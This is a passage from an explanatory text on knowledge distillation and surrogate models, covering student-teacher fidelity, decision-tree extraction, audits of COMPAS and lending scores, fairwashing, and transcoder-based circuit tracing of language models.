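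The other possible cause was the training itself, and the evidence for this is stronger. If a student fails to match its teacher even on the images it trains on, the training has not achieved its goal. With heavily altered images, agreement on the training data fell as low as 60%, even though student and teacher had the same architecture. In a simplified experiment with 20-layer networks, agreement on the training data was 79% after 300 passes and only 83% after 5,000.

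A perfect solution existed, because the student could have had the teacher's own weights. Stanton and colleagues started some students from a mix of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training still got stuck at a poor copy when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mix, but reached nearly 100% agreement at 37.5%. They conclude that failed optimisation is a root cause of low fidelity. They also point out that unfamiliar images help determine what the student should be, but make the teacher harder to match.

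A readable student may instead be too simple to match its teacher. Algorithms such as CORELS can find the best short rule list for a given set of conditions, so optimisation needn't fail, but even the best list may not behave like the network. Stanton and colleagues could rule out lack of capacity only because their students were as large as their teachers.

### What later experiments found

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale, with over 4,000 models for images, sound and text. It compared each distilled student with two controls, one trained independently from the same starting weights and one distilled from a fake teacher that rated every class equally likely.

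On TinyImageNet, another set of photographs, an independent network disagreed with the teacher on 15.3% of test images and a distilled student on 15.1%. This teacher had fitted its training labels almost perfectly, so its soft targets can have added little to the labels, the situation the banking paper warns about. When the researchers trained the teacher on distorted images, it fitted the labels less closely and the student copied more. The independent network disagreed with this teacher on 19.6% of test images and the student on 13.6%.

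The fake teacher produced the most accurate students in both cases. So a student that improves after distillation may not have learned anything from its teacher. Softer targets may help simply by discouraging overconfidence.

When students did copy their teacher, they copied its mistakes disproportionately. With a teacher trained on distorted images, agreement between student and teacher rose by about 12 percentage points over the best control on images the teacher got wrong, far more than on images it got right. Part of this difference is probably because good models already agree on most of the images they get right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise. Still, Mason-Williams and colleagues showed that distillation can pass on a specific error planted in the teacher.

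Mason-Williams and colleagues also report that raising the temperature reduces copying, whereas Stanton and colleagues got better fidelity at a temperature of 4 than at 1. The loss formula printed in the Mason-Williams paper has no T² factor, so a higher temperature may simply have weakened the teacher's influence.

Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, found that students agreed with their teachers on 95.3% to 95.5% of images across four pairs of networks and two kinds of distillation, whether or not the student had become more accurate. These figures alone are weak evidence of fidelity. The teachers were about 95.3% accurate and the students about 95%, so they had to agree on at least 90% of images, and Yaşar's tables give no agreement figure for students trained without a teacher.

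Other experiments found more copying. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested distillation on models that identify particles from the sprays of debris they leave in a detector. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs tested, cutting the divergence by more than half on average. It removed many more mistakes than it added, but it made students worse on some groups of cases by pulling them towards the teacher's errors. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compared decision boundaries, the places where a small change in the input changes a model's answer. On coloured digits, a kind of image the students had not trained on, similarity to the teacher's boundary was 0.671 for a distilled student and 0.416 for an independent one.

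Distillation can transfer a teacher's behaviour, but how much depends so heavily on the data and the teacher that a lender would have to measure it for its own pair of models. A useful measurement would include a comparison with a student trained independently of the teacher.

### Fidelity in language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and tested them on 19 tasks, including arithmetic problems and commonsense questions. Distillation improved the smallest models by up to about 10% on average. The researchers then checked whether the best-performing students also followed their teachers most closely.

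Students that performed better generally did not agree more with their teachers. On the six arithmetic tasks, the correlation between performance and agreement on the final answer ranged from −0.63 to −0.09, and only −0.63 and −0.37 were statistically significant. On the commonsense tasks, no correlation was significant. Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of student and teacher. On arithmetic, the correlations between performance and agreement in reasoning ranged from −0.25 to 0.01, and none were significant.

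Elsewhere in the paper, "student performance" means the improvement from distillation. If it means that here too, the negative correlations may partly reflect small models having the most to gain. The main measure of reasoning fidelity, BLEU, counts overlapping words and phrases, so a student that solved a problem the same way in different words would score badly. A second measure, based on similarity of meaning, gave nearly the same rankings, but it too compares only what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they reached the answer.

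The teacher's answers still mattered. When the researchers added heavy random noise to one teacher's scores, its student's arithmetic accuracy fell from 56% to 6%. So a student can depend on its teacher for its ability even when the best students are not the ones that match their teachers most closely.

### The same answers for different reasons

Even perfect agreement on a test set would not show how the student reaches its answers. Suppose the lender's network refuses people for heavy debt, and its student has learned to refuse people with three or more late payments. Among 1,000 past applicants, 480 have both problems, 480 have neither, 20 have only the debt, and 20 have only the late payments. The two models agree on 960 of them, or 96%.

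The 20 with only the debt are in the same position as the applicant who paid on time after a misleading refusal letter. The student would approve them, but the network would refuse them. Few such people appear in the old data, but anyone with both problems who acts on the student's rule ends up with only the debt. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues more generally that distillation constrains only the behaviour someone chose to match, on the inputs someone chose to use. Wang wants researchers to report what a student has lost as well as the scores it has kept.

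In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) looked for such differences inside GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and DistilGPT-2, a student with half as many layers. They gave both models number sequences hidden among other words and had them predict the next number. Both models gave the right answer a higher probability than a repeat of the last number, typically about 450 times higher for the teacher and about 43 times higher for the student. The teacher had an attention head that picked out earlier items of the same kind, but the student had no equivalent. The student also relied more heavily on fewer parts, so damage to any one of them would do more harm.

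Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, tested the same pair on two other tasks. The first was completing sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the answer is Ana. GPT-2 got 94.8% right and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. The teacher has attention heads that copy the right name, but none of the student's heads did this. The second task was finishing phrases such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The student was right 87.3% of the time, against 94.0% for the teacher, and a head in the student's fourth layer had almost the same attention pattern as a crucial head in the teacher's ninth.

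Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this head as a mechanism that the student moved to an earlier layer. But DistilGPT-2's developers initialized it with weights from every other layer of GPT-2, and the two heads have the same number within their layers, so a simpler explanation may be that the student kept a head it was given. The student's general prediction error, about 50% higher than the teacher's by the usual measure, did not indicate which ability had survived.

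Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Joint learning of interpretation and distillation*, argue that a student should learn the reasons for its teacher's predictions as well as the predictions themselves. Their teacher was a large collection of decision trees, and their student was a neural network. They credited each feature according to the path that a case took through the teacher's trees, then trained an extra output on the student to reproduce those credits. The top feature was the same for student and teacher in 47% to 80% of cases, depending on the dataset.

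This overlap is weak evidence that the student and teacher share reasons, because the extra output was trained to imitate the teacher's explanations. Like a probe, that output can't show that the student's answers depend on the same features. Training the student on answers and explanations together improved its predictions only slightly. On one dataset, a score for ranking cases correctly rose from 0.7645 to 0.7660.

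Other methods add a term to the loss that compares how the student and teacher reach their outputs. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) penalises the student when its explanations differ from the teacher's, and reports closer agreement with the teacher and higher accuracy, including on test images that differ from the training images. This approach can only be as good as the explanation method, and some saliency maps barely depend on the network they are meant to explain. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) instead matches parts of the student's internal computation to corresponding parts of the teacher's, which requires access to the teacher's internals and a way to decide which parts correspond.

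Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on what the student is for. Suppose somebody distils the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, and the student learns to use the animal's shape instead. The student would be an improvement if it were replacing the teacher, but it would be wrong as an explanation of the teacher, and it would hide the flaw that the person reading it was probably looking for.

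## Using the student to explain the teacher

Suppose the lender keeps its network, distils it into a small decision tree, and reads the tree to find out why the network rejects applicants. The tree is readable by construction, but the network still makes every decision, so the tree is a post hoc explanation.

### Growing a tree from a network's answers

Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data towards the bottom of the tree. If the lender has 1,000 old loans and every question splits them in half, only about 60 are left for choosing a question at the fifth level. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced an algorithm called TREPAN that avoids this by making up new cases and running the network on them. For the lender's network, it would work like this:

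1. Run the network on the training loans and replace each true outcome with the network's prediction.
2. Pick the branch of the tree where another question could most improve the match with the network.
3. Make up applicants who would reach that branch, until there are at least 1,000 cases there, and run the network on them.
4. Choose the question that best separates the network's refusals from its approvals. A question can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
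5. End a branch if the network gives nearly everyone in it the same answer.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the tree has 15 questions or no branches left to split.

In step 2, TREPAN gives each branch a priority:

priority = share of cases that reach the branch × (1 − agreement with the network there)

A branch that 40% of applicants reach, with 90% agreement, has a priority of 0.04. A branch that 10% reach, with 50% agreement, has a priority of 0.05, so TREPAN splits the smaller branch first.

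The limit of 15 questions keeps the tree readable. Craven and Shavlik acknowledge that describing some networks closely might take a very large tree. They tested TREPAN on four problems:

| Data | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

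The heart disease result is good evidence of copying, since two models with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on only about 72% of cases. The gene promoter result is much weaker evidence, because that tree matched the true answers more often than it matched the network it was supposed to describe. Craven and Shavlik gave no agreement figures for trees grown directly from the data. Those figures would have helped to distinguish copying from agreement that arises because both models are often right.

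TREPAN also shares a weakness with permutation importance. It draws each feature's value separately, so some of the made-up applicants have combinations of income and debt that no real applicant would have. The tree may then use some of its questions to match the network on those combinations.

### Additive students

A tree is awkward for showing how risk changes as debt rises from nothing to $50,000. An additive student shows this as a curve. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained additive models to copy networks with two layers of 512 neurons. If F(x) is the network's score for a case, training chooses the curves h that minimise the average of

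(F(x) − h₀ − h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₂) − …)²

The network only has to score a set of cases once, and nobody needs to see its weights.

To check whether the curves describe the network, Tan and colleagues trained it on pneumonia records in which experts had grouped blood oxygen and breathing rate into bands. The student received only the original, ungrouped measurements, yet its curves had steps at the boundaries of the bands, which it could only have learned from the network's outputs.

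They also compared additive students with other ways of summarising a whole network, including SHAP values averaged into curves. On a set of loan scores, the students' typical error in matching the network was about 1.7, against 4.8 for the SHAP curves. On FICO's credit data, all the methods had nearly the same error.

Additive students have trouble with interactions. The lender's network gave probabilities of 0.05, 0.78, 0.30 and 0.81 for the four combinations of low or high debt with no or two late payments. The additive model that fits these four numbers best is

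score = 0.105 + 0.62 for high debt + 0.14 for two late payments

The student's outputs are 0.105, 0.725, 0.245 and 0.865, each 0.055 away from the network's. That is fairly close, but late payments add 0.14 in the student regardless of debt, while in the network they add 0.25 when debt is low and 0.03 when it is high. A joint term for debt and late payments would remove the error, but Tan and colleagues mostly avoid such terms because they make the student harder to read.

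People sometimes use a student to learn about the world as well as about its teacher. In *Distilling Black-Box Travel Mode Choice Model for Behavioral Interpretation*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) distilled a model that predicted which commuters in Ann Arbor would switch to an on-demand transit service. They argue that planners should trust the student only if the teacher is accurate, the student matches the teacher, and the student is itself accurate on new cases. These conditions are sensible for a claim about commuters. A refused loan applicant, however, is asking about the teacher itself, so only the match between student and teacher matters to her. An inaccurate teacher needs explaining at least as much as an accurate one.

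### Auditing a secret score

TREPAN requires querying the model, which outsiders often can't do. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) requires only a table of past cases listing each person's features, secret score and actual outcome. The auditor trains one additive model to predict the score and another, on the same features, to predict the outcome. Because both models are sums of curves, the auditor can subtract one from the other, feature by feature. If the curve for late payments is higher in the model of a loan score than in the model of actual defaults, the score seems to penalise late payments more than the defaults justify.

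The method worked on two scores whose inputs were known. One was Goel and colleagues' police search rule, which gives 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances. The student recovered those points from a table with 40 features and gave every other feature zero. The other was a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used eight of them. The student's curves were flat for the other eight, including race and sex, even though those eight helped to predict shootings in the outcome model.

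Tan and colleagues then applied the method to COMPAS, using ProPublica's records from Broward County. The two models agreed about the effect of prior offences but not about 18- and 19-year-olds. The copy of COMPAS rated this age group as low risk, although their actual risk appeared to be the highest of any age. It also rated black defendants as higher risk, and white defendants as lower risk, than the outcomes supported.

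But none of the students copied COMPAS well. The typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, even for random forests, and 3,000 additional cases barely reduced it. Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used information missing from the records, and devised a test. If a score depends on a missing feature that also predicts the outcome, the two models should tend to make their larger errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, and close to zero for the other three scores they audited.

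One of those three was a risk score from the online lender Lending Club. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than for later ones. The copy of Lending Club's score showed a much smaller effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have updated its score slowly, but they caution that a difference between two curves can have several causes and that the method can't identify the right one.

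### Whether explanations must be wrong

Rudin argues that explanations like these "must be wrong", since the owner of a black box could replace it with any readable surrogate that matched it perfectly. Rudin adds that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and that someone who can't tell whether an explanation is correct can't trust it. A lender can partly avoid this by running both models on each applicant and withholding the surrogate's reason whenever they disagree. But this won't catch cases where both models refuse the same person for different reasons.

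A surrogate can match at least one kind of model perfectly. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) turned random forests into single trees that give the same prediction for every possible input. This is feasible because each question in a forest compares one feature with a cut-off. The cut-offs divide all possible applicants into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same prediction. With four cut-offs for debt, three for income and two for late payments, there are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 boxes. The algorithm finds the smallest tree for small groups of boxes, then uses those results for larger groups, until it has the smallest tree that gives the forest's prediction for every box.

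"Smallest" can mean having the fewest leaves or needing the fewest questions for the hardest case. The forests in the experiments had ten trees with at most eight leaves each:

| Data | Leaves in the forest | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Shallowest exact tree | Shallowest tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO loans | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| COMPAS records | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
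| Average of six datasets | 51 | 227 | 567 | 33 |

For the FICO loans, the exact tree has 39 leaves, fewer than the forest, and a patient reader could follow it. This refutes the literal claim but not the rest of Rudin's argument. Once a lender has used the forest to find the tree, it no longer needs the forest, and Rudin would say that the forest had been interpretable all along.

The breast cancer tree is also exact, but nobody could understand a tree with 890 leaves. Much of its size comes from matching the forest on combinations of features that never occur. Vidal and colleagues therefore pruned the trees by removing any question that had training cases on only one side. Average accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%, but a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest. The two can disagree about a new applicant unlike anyone in the training data, and such applicants may be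 the ones most likely to question a refusal.

Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024), in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, limit the surrogate tree's size by fixing its depth from the start, and accept some disagreement with the forest. To make up for the lost flexibility, they let each question test a weighted sum of several features, which makes individual questions harder to read.

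Exact surrogates also become impractical for larger models. Even checking that a tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Vidal and colleagues say that exact copies of neural networks are typically infeasible.

Even an exact tree doesn't compute its answers as the forest does. Suppose six of the forest's ten trees vote to refuse one applicant and all ten vote to refuse another. The exact tree refuses both without showing that the first case was close. In one of Vidal and colleagues' examples, the exact tree begins with a question that no tree in the forest begins with. The lender could still rely on the exact tree to tell an applicant what would have reversed her refusal, because that depends only on the outputs, but it would be a poor guide to how the forest reached its decision.

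### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

This gap between matching outputs and matching calculations is central to a dispute about race and COMPAS. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a regression that predicted which of 6,172 defendants had received a medium or high score instead of a low one. Its inputs included race, age, sex, prior offences and whether the person later reoffended. With the other inputs equal, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

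Rudin treats the regression as a surrogate for COMPAS and objects that a surrogate can use race even if the original doesn't. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to show how this could have happened. The documentation for COMPAS describes a formula in which age has a straight-line effect. If so, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, because they belong mostly to people with nothing else on their record. The line was bent instead, with each additional year lowering the general score by about 0.056 up to age 33 but by only 0.021 after 50. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so a regression that handled age wrongly could attribute to race part of the effect of age.

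Rudin and colleagues subtracted this estimated age effect from the scores and used four kinds of model to predict what was left. The typical error ranged from 0.506 to 0.562 with race among the inputs, and from 0.520 to 0.572 without it. For every surrogate that used race, another that ignored it was almost as accurate. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

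Their criticism doesn't quite fit the regression that ProPublica published. Rudin and colleagues say it assumes a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's table shows three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Bands don't require a straight line, but they treat a 26-year-old the same as a 44-year-old, so race could still have picked up some of the effect of age within a band.

The evidence against a role for race is also limited. Adding race reduced the error slightly in every comparison. The records lacked the 22 questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use that feed into COMPAS, some of which may correlate with race. Rudin and colleagues say that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their reconstruction. They also point out that missing answers can distort additive surrogates fitted to ProPublica's data, which is a reason for caution about the race result from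 Distill-and-Compare.

ProPublica's 45% may well be an accurate summary of who received which scores, but it can't establish what the formula contains. Rudin and colleagues mention a better way to report such evidence. Fisher and colleagues considered all the models that approximate COMPAS well and found the ones that depended most and least on race. If the range between them includes zero dependence, the scores alone can't show that COMPAS uses race.

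ProPublica's best-known finding doesn't depend on a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues answer this finding differently, by showing that a model based only on age would be about as unfair by the same measure.

### Students that change from run to run

Surrogates can also conflict even when the features stay the same. In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) trained one random forest on mammography data and distilled it 100 times, each time with a new set of 1,000 artificial cases. The students were trees with at most three questions on any path. The most common tree appeared in only 44% of the runs, and some of the others began with the tumour's margin instead of its shape. On another breast cancer dataset, the most common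 tree appeared in 11% of the runs.

The teacher never changed, so these differences came entirely from the artificial cases. When two candidate trees match the teacher almost equally well, a small random sample can favour either. More cases make the choice more reliable. If d is the gap between the two trees' average losses and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from case to case, the number of cases needed for 95% confidence that a new sample would favour the same tree is about

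n = 2 × 1.645² × σ² / d²

With σ = 0.5 and d = 0.05, about 540 cases are enough. If d is only 0.005, the lender needs about 54,000. That is feasible because running the network on another artificial applicant takes almost no computation.

Zhou and colleagues applied this calculation to many candidate trees at once and kept adding cases, up to 100,000. The most common tree then appeared in all 100 runs on the mammography data and in 94 of 100 on the other dataset. For short rule lists on the mammography data, the share of runs that produced the most common list rose from 21% to 94%.

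This solves a problem for a lender, whose refusal letters would otherwise depend on a random number. The runs agree because they all find the best small tree for a particular kind of artificial case, but that tree may still not be faithful to the network. The method also doesn't address the teacher's instability, since retraining the forest on slightly different patients could lead to a different tree.

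### Choosing a misleading student on purpose

If many surrogates match a model about equally well, its owner can choose the one that looks best. Researchers call this fairwashing when the chosen surrogate makes an unfair model appear fair. Rudin and colleagues were investigating someone else's model when they fitted pairs of surrogates to COMPAS, one with race and one without. A company that wanted its own model to look fair could easily fit the same kind of pairs and publish only the surrogates without race.

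An owner can fairwash a model without tampering with it, whereas Slack and colleagues altered theirs to deceive LIME and SHAP. Suppose the lender's network assesses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them women, and refuses 50 women whom it would have approved if they had been men. The lender publishes a rule list that doesn't use gender and matches the network on everyone except those 50. The list agrees with the network on 95% of all applicants, a higher rate than Craven and Shavlik's trees achieved on three of their four problems, but on only 50% of the women.

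A regulator could therefore ask the lender to report the surrogate's agreement with the network separately for men and women. It could also require the lender to fit surrogates with gender included, as Tan and colleagues deliberately do with race and sex in their audits, and to report how much the role of gender varies among surrogates that match the network equally well. These checks require the network's actual decisions, so a customer who sees only the published rules cannot tell whether the surrogate represents the network faithfully or was selected to mislead.

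### Replacement models inside a language model

Researchers can also distil parts of a network and leave the rest unchanged. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a more readable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to replace the neuron layers of an 18-layer language model, which do the processing between the attention layers. The transcoder receives the same inputs as the neuron layers and learns to produce the same outputs using features, most of which are inactive at any one time. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder imitates a calculation, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which only describes the numbers at one point in a network.

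The language model with the transcoder in place is called the replacement model, and it is a rough copy of the original. With the largest transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the research. TREPAN's trees had much higher agreement, but they chose between two answers, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens.

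A copy that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. At every layer and position in the text, they also add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed. If a neuron layer's output was 5.0 and the features supply 4.2, the error term is 0.8. With these corrections, the copy reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. The researchers can then draw a graph of how the input tokens, features and error terms affected one another and the answer.

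The corrected copy matches by construction, like the sum of concepts and residual in Steerling-8B, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Error terms have no description, so any influence that passes through them remains unexplained. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the attention patterns are fixed.

Researchers can get better evidence by intervening on the model. With *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for this method available on PyPI, they can set a feature to any value and see how the model's output changes. If the graph shows that a feature raised the probability of an answer, switching the feature off should lower it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

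The objection to surrogate trees also applies to transcoders. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by different steps. A transcoder could produce the right outputs by a mechanism that the original doesn't use.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial network whose mechanism the researchers knew. The network worked in several steps, but the transcoder replaced them with a sum of single-step shortcuts that produced the same behaviour. In the lender's case, a language model might infer from "my employer closed" that an applicant has lost her job, and from the lost job that she may default. Since a transcoder's features can add directly to later layers, one feature could link the closure straight to the default.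 The graph would then omit the job loss, although changing that signal in the original model would change the prediction. An intervention could expose the mistake, but only if somebody thought to test a step missing from the graph.

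## Using the student in place of the teacher

If the lender retires its network and lets the distilled tree decide loans, the tree no longer has to describe the network faithfully. A disagreement between the two about an applicant matters only if the tree is wrong about her. Some disagreement may even be welcome because, as Stanton and colleagues point out, a student that matches its teacher exactly can't outperform it.

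The lender could also have trained a tree on its old loans without building a network. Whether the network was worth building depends on how much it helps the lender find a good tree.

### Searching for a tree with an ensemble's help

A black box can help find a readable model without supplying the labels that model is fitted to. McTavish, Zhong and colleagues, including Rudin, showed this for decision trees in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021). They trained a boosted ensemble, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the ones before it, and used it to narrow the search for a single tree. The search minimises the error on the true labels plus a penalty of λ for each leaf, much as CORELS does for rule lists.

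The main obstacle is the number of possible questions. A tree can split applicants between any two neighbouring incomes in the data, so 20,000 people with different incomes allow 19,999 cut-offs. In a Dutch dataset on reoffending, nine features produced 53,890 yes-or-no questions. The ensemble helps to cut the search down in three ways:

1. The search considers only cut-offs that the ensemble uses. A program removes the least important one, retrains the ensemble on the rest, and repeats this until the ensemble's accuracy on the training data drops.
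2. A limit on depth caps the number of questions on any path. A formula gives a depth at which single trees are at least as flexible as the ensemble, such as 15 for an ensemble of 100 trees with three questions per path. This is a cautious figure, and in the experiments the limit was usually between 2 and 5.
3. The ensemble's mistakes serve as a guess at the lowest error that any subtree could achieve. Once the search finds a subtree that does as well as this guess, it moves on.

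To see how the guess saves work, suppose λ is 0.005 and the lender has 1,000 old loans. One branch of the tree contains 200 of them, and the ensemble gets 30 of those wrong. If the tree stopped there and refused everyone in the branch, it would make 34 mistakes, for a score of

34/1,000 + 0.005 = 0.039

Another question would mean at least two leaves. If no subtree can beat the ensemble's 30 mistakes, the score would be at least

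30/1,000 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.040

The search therefore ends the branch without trying further questions. This could be wrong, since a subtree might have made only 20 mistakes.

Even with such guesses, McTavish and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the final tree can be than the ensemble. Take any single tree that gives the same answers as the slimmed-down ensemble on the training data, and call it the matching tree. Then, on the training data,

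tree's error − ensemble's error ≤ λ × (leaves in the matching tree − leaves in the final tree)

If λ is 0.005 and the final tree has 8 leaves to the matching tree's 12, the final tree's error is at most 0.005 × 4, or 2 percentage points, higher than the ensemble's. When the search is exhaustive, the matching tree is one of the candidates, so the final tree must have scored at least as well, and any accuracy it gave up must have been offset by having fewer leaves. The harder part of the proof shows that the guesses about error don't weaken this limit.

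The guarantee covers only training error, and it is weak if the matching tree is large. With 200 leaves in the matching tree and 8 in the final one, the allowed gap is 96 percentage points. The depth limit must also be large enough to allow the matching tree. A limit of 5 allows at most 32 leaves, so the guarantee may not cover some of the experiments.

The results below are for DL8.5, an existing program that searches for the best tree of a given depth. The depth limit was 5 with and without the ensemble's help:

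| Data | Possible questions | Search time with help | Test accuracy with help | Test accuracy without help, after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS records | 134 | 0.5 seconds | 68.2% | 67.1% |
| Later charges, Broward County | 588 | 0.1 seconds | 59.1% | 59.0% |
| Reoffending, Netherlands | 53,890 | 0.1 seconds | 70.9% | 66.6% |
| FICO loans | 1,917 | 0.1 seconds | 70.9% | 70.6% |
| Takeaway coupons | 87 | 0.1 seconds | 74.4% | 74.7% |
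| Restaurant coupons | 87 | 0.1 seconds | 76.4% | 75.2% |

Without the ensemble's guidance, the program ran out of time on all six datasets. But the best tree it had found by then was about as accurate as the guided one on every dataset except the Dutch one, so the guidance mostly saved time. Guidance mattered more for a second program, GOSDT. Without it, GOSDT ran out of memory on three of the six datasets and returned no tree for them.

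A poor ensemble can make the search worse. On 100 artificial points arranged in two spirals, an ensemble of one-question trees was only about 75% accurate, and the trees it guided had a worse balance of size and accuracy than trees found without it. A better ensemble fixed this. The guide can also be an interpretable model. McTavish and colleagues took cut-offs from an explainable boosting machine, the readable additive model, by looking for jumps in its curves. The resulting trees fitted the training data slightly less well than those guided by the boosted ensemble, but were still about as accurate as a large ensemble.

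Better search algorithms may reduce the need for a guide. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, search thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves, where a poor choice does little harm. This is over 100 times faster than searching for the optimal tree, with almost no loss of accuracy. They cite earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, and as many as 10 points more accurate on some datasets. However, their experiments still take the cut-offs from an ensemble.

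### Distilling a network into logic gates

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, use a teacher in the ordinary way, as a source of answers. Their student is a logic network. Its first layer turns each number into a yes or no by comparing it with a cut-off. Each neuron in the later layers combines two yes-or-no values with an operation such as AND or OR. The last layer counts the votes for each possible outcome and picks the one with the most.

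Such networks are hard to train because nobody can shift an AND slightly towards an OR. During training, each neuron therefore uses a weighted mixture of operations, and the program keeps only the strongest at the end. The training signal fades as it passes back through layers of these mixtures. Suh and Jha hoped that a teacher's soft targets would provide a stronger signal than plain labels. They tried four versions of distillation on 20 tabular datasets, with a conventional neural network as the teacher.

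They report improvements of up to 15 percentage points, but they chose the best of the four versions for each dataset by its test score. This method will show some improvement by chance even if distillation has no effect. In the version where the researchers tuned the distillation settings together with the rest of the network, the student beat an undistilled logic network on 10 datasets, lost on 8 and tied on 2. Its accuracy averaged 77.1% over all 20 datasets, compared with 76.9% for the undistilled network and 85.5% for the teachers. These figures give each class equal weight, so a model can't score well by always predicting the most common one. Across the four versions, the average change from distillation ranged from −0.6 to +0.9 points.

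Some students were much less accurate than their teachers. On a letter recognition task, the teacher was 97.0% accurate and the best student 75.5%. On data about strokes, all four distilled versions did worse than the logic network trained on labels alone. One student outperformed its teacher on a heart disease dataset, scoring 86.6% against 83.8%.

As with the tree search, the clearest benefit may be time. On a large census income dataset, finding good settings and training a logic network without a teacher took 13 hours and gave an accuracy of 82.64%. Distilling from a teacher network without the search for settings took about 3 hours and gave 82.60%. Suh and Jha present this as a single example.

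How readable the students are depends on the dataset. The smallest had 9 operations, such as a comparison or an AND, and the largest had 1,908. In the version with joint tuning, half of the 20 students had more than 100. A patient reader could follow 9 operations, or even 40, but in a logic network with 1,908, as in a tree with 10,000 leaves, they could read individual steps without being able to follow the whole.

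Suh and Jha trace how a small student model uses four blood measurements to correctly predict liver disease in one patient, by 8 votes to 7. They attribute the prediction to the patient's ALP level being above 40.62 and the AST and GGT levels being below 55.09 and 36.22. These conditions did produce the votes for disease, but the explanation omits the seven votes for "healthy", so it doesn't show how close the decision was. A doctor might also ask why a lower AST level counts towards disease, since liver damage usually raises it. With a model this small, the doctor can at least see the odd rule and question it.

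### Formulas and phrase scores

A student can also be a formula. In 2020, Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained neural networks to predict how objects in a physical system affect one another, and pushed the networks to pass as little information as possible between objects. They then ran symbolic regression on separate parts of the trained network, which is much easier than searching for one formula for the whole system. In simulations with known forces, the method recovered the correct laws. It also produced a new formula for the concentration of dark matter, which physicists can use without the network and which predicted unfamiliar cases better than the network did.

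For text, Chandan Singh and colleagues used a language model to train an additive model that gives each word or short phrase a fixed score. The language model represents phrases as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar phrases, so training can give a sensible score to a phrase that is rare in the data. After training, a table stores every phrase's score and the language model is no longer needed. The lender could use such a table on applicants' letters and show which phrases counted against them. It would still miss anything that depends on the relationship between distant parts of a letter.

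### What an accurate student proves

An accurate student proves that an accurate readable model exists for the task, as Rudin's Rashomon set argument predicts for many datasets. But it doesn't prove that the lender needed the network to find that model.

Rudin questions the related belief that black boxes uncover hidden patterns that readable models miss. She argues that a readable model might also find and use any pattern important enough to improve a black box's predictions, if the researcher chooses a flexible enough form and can solve the harder search problem. A teacher could help with that search.

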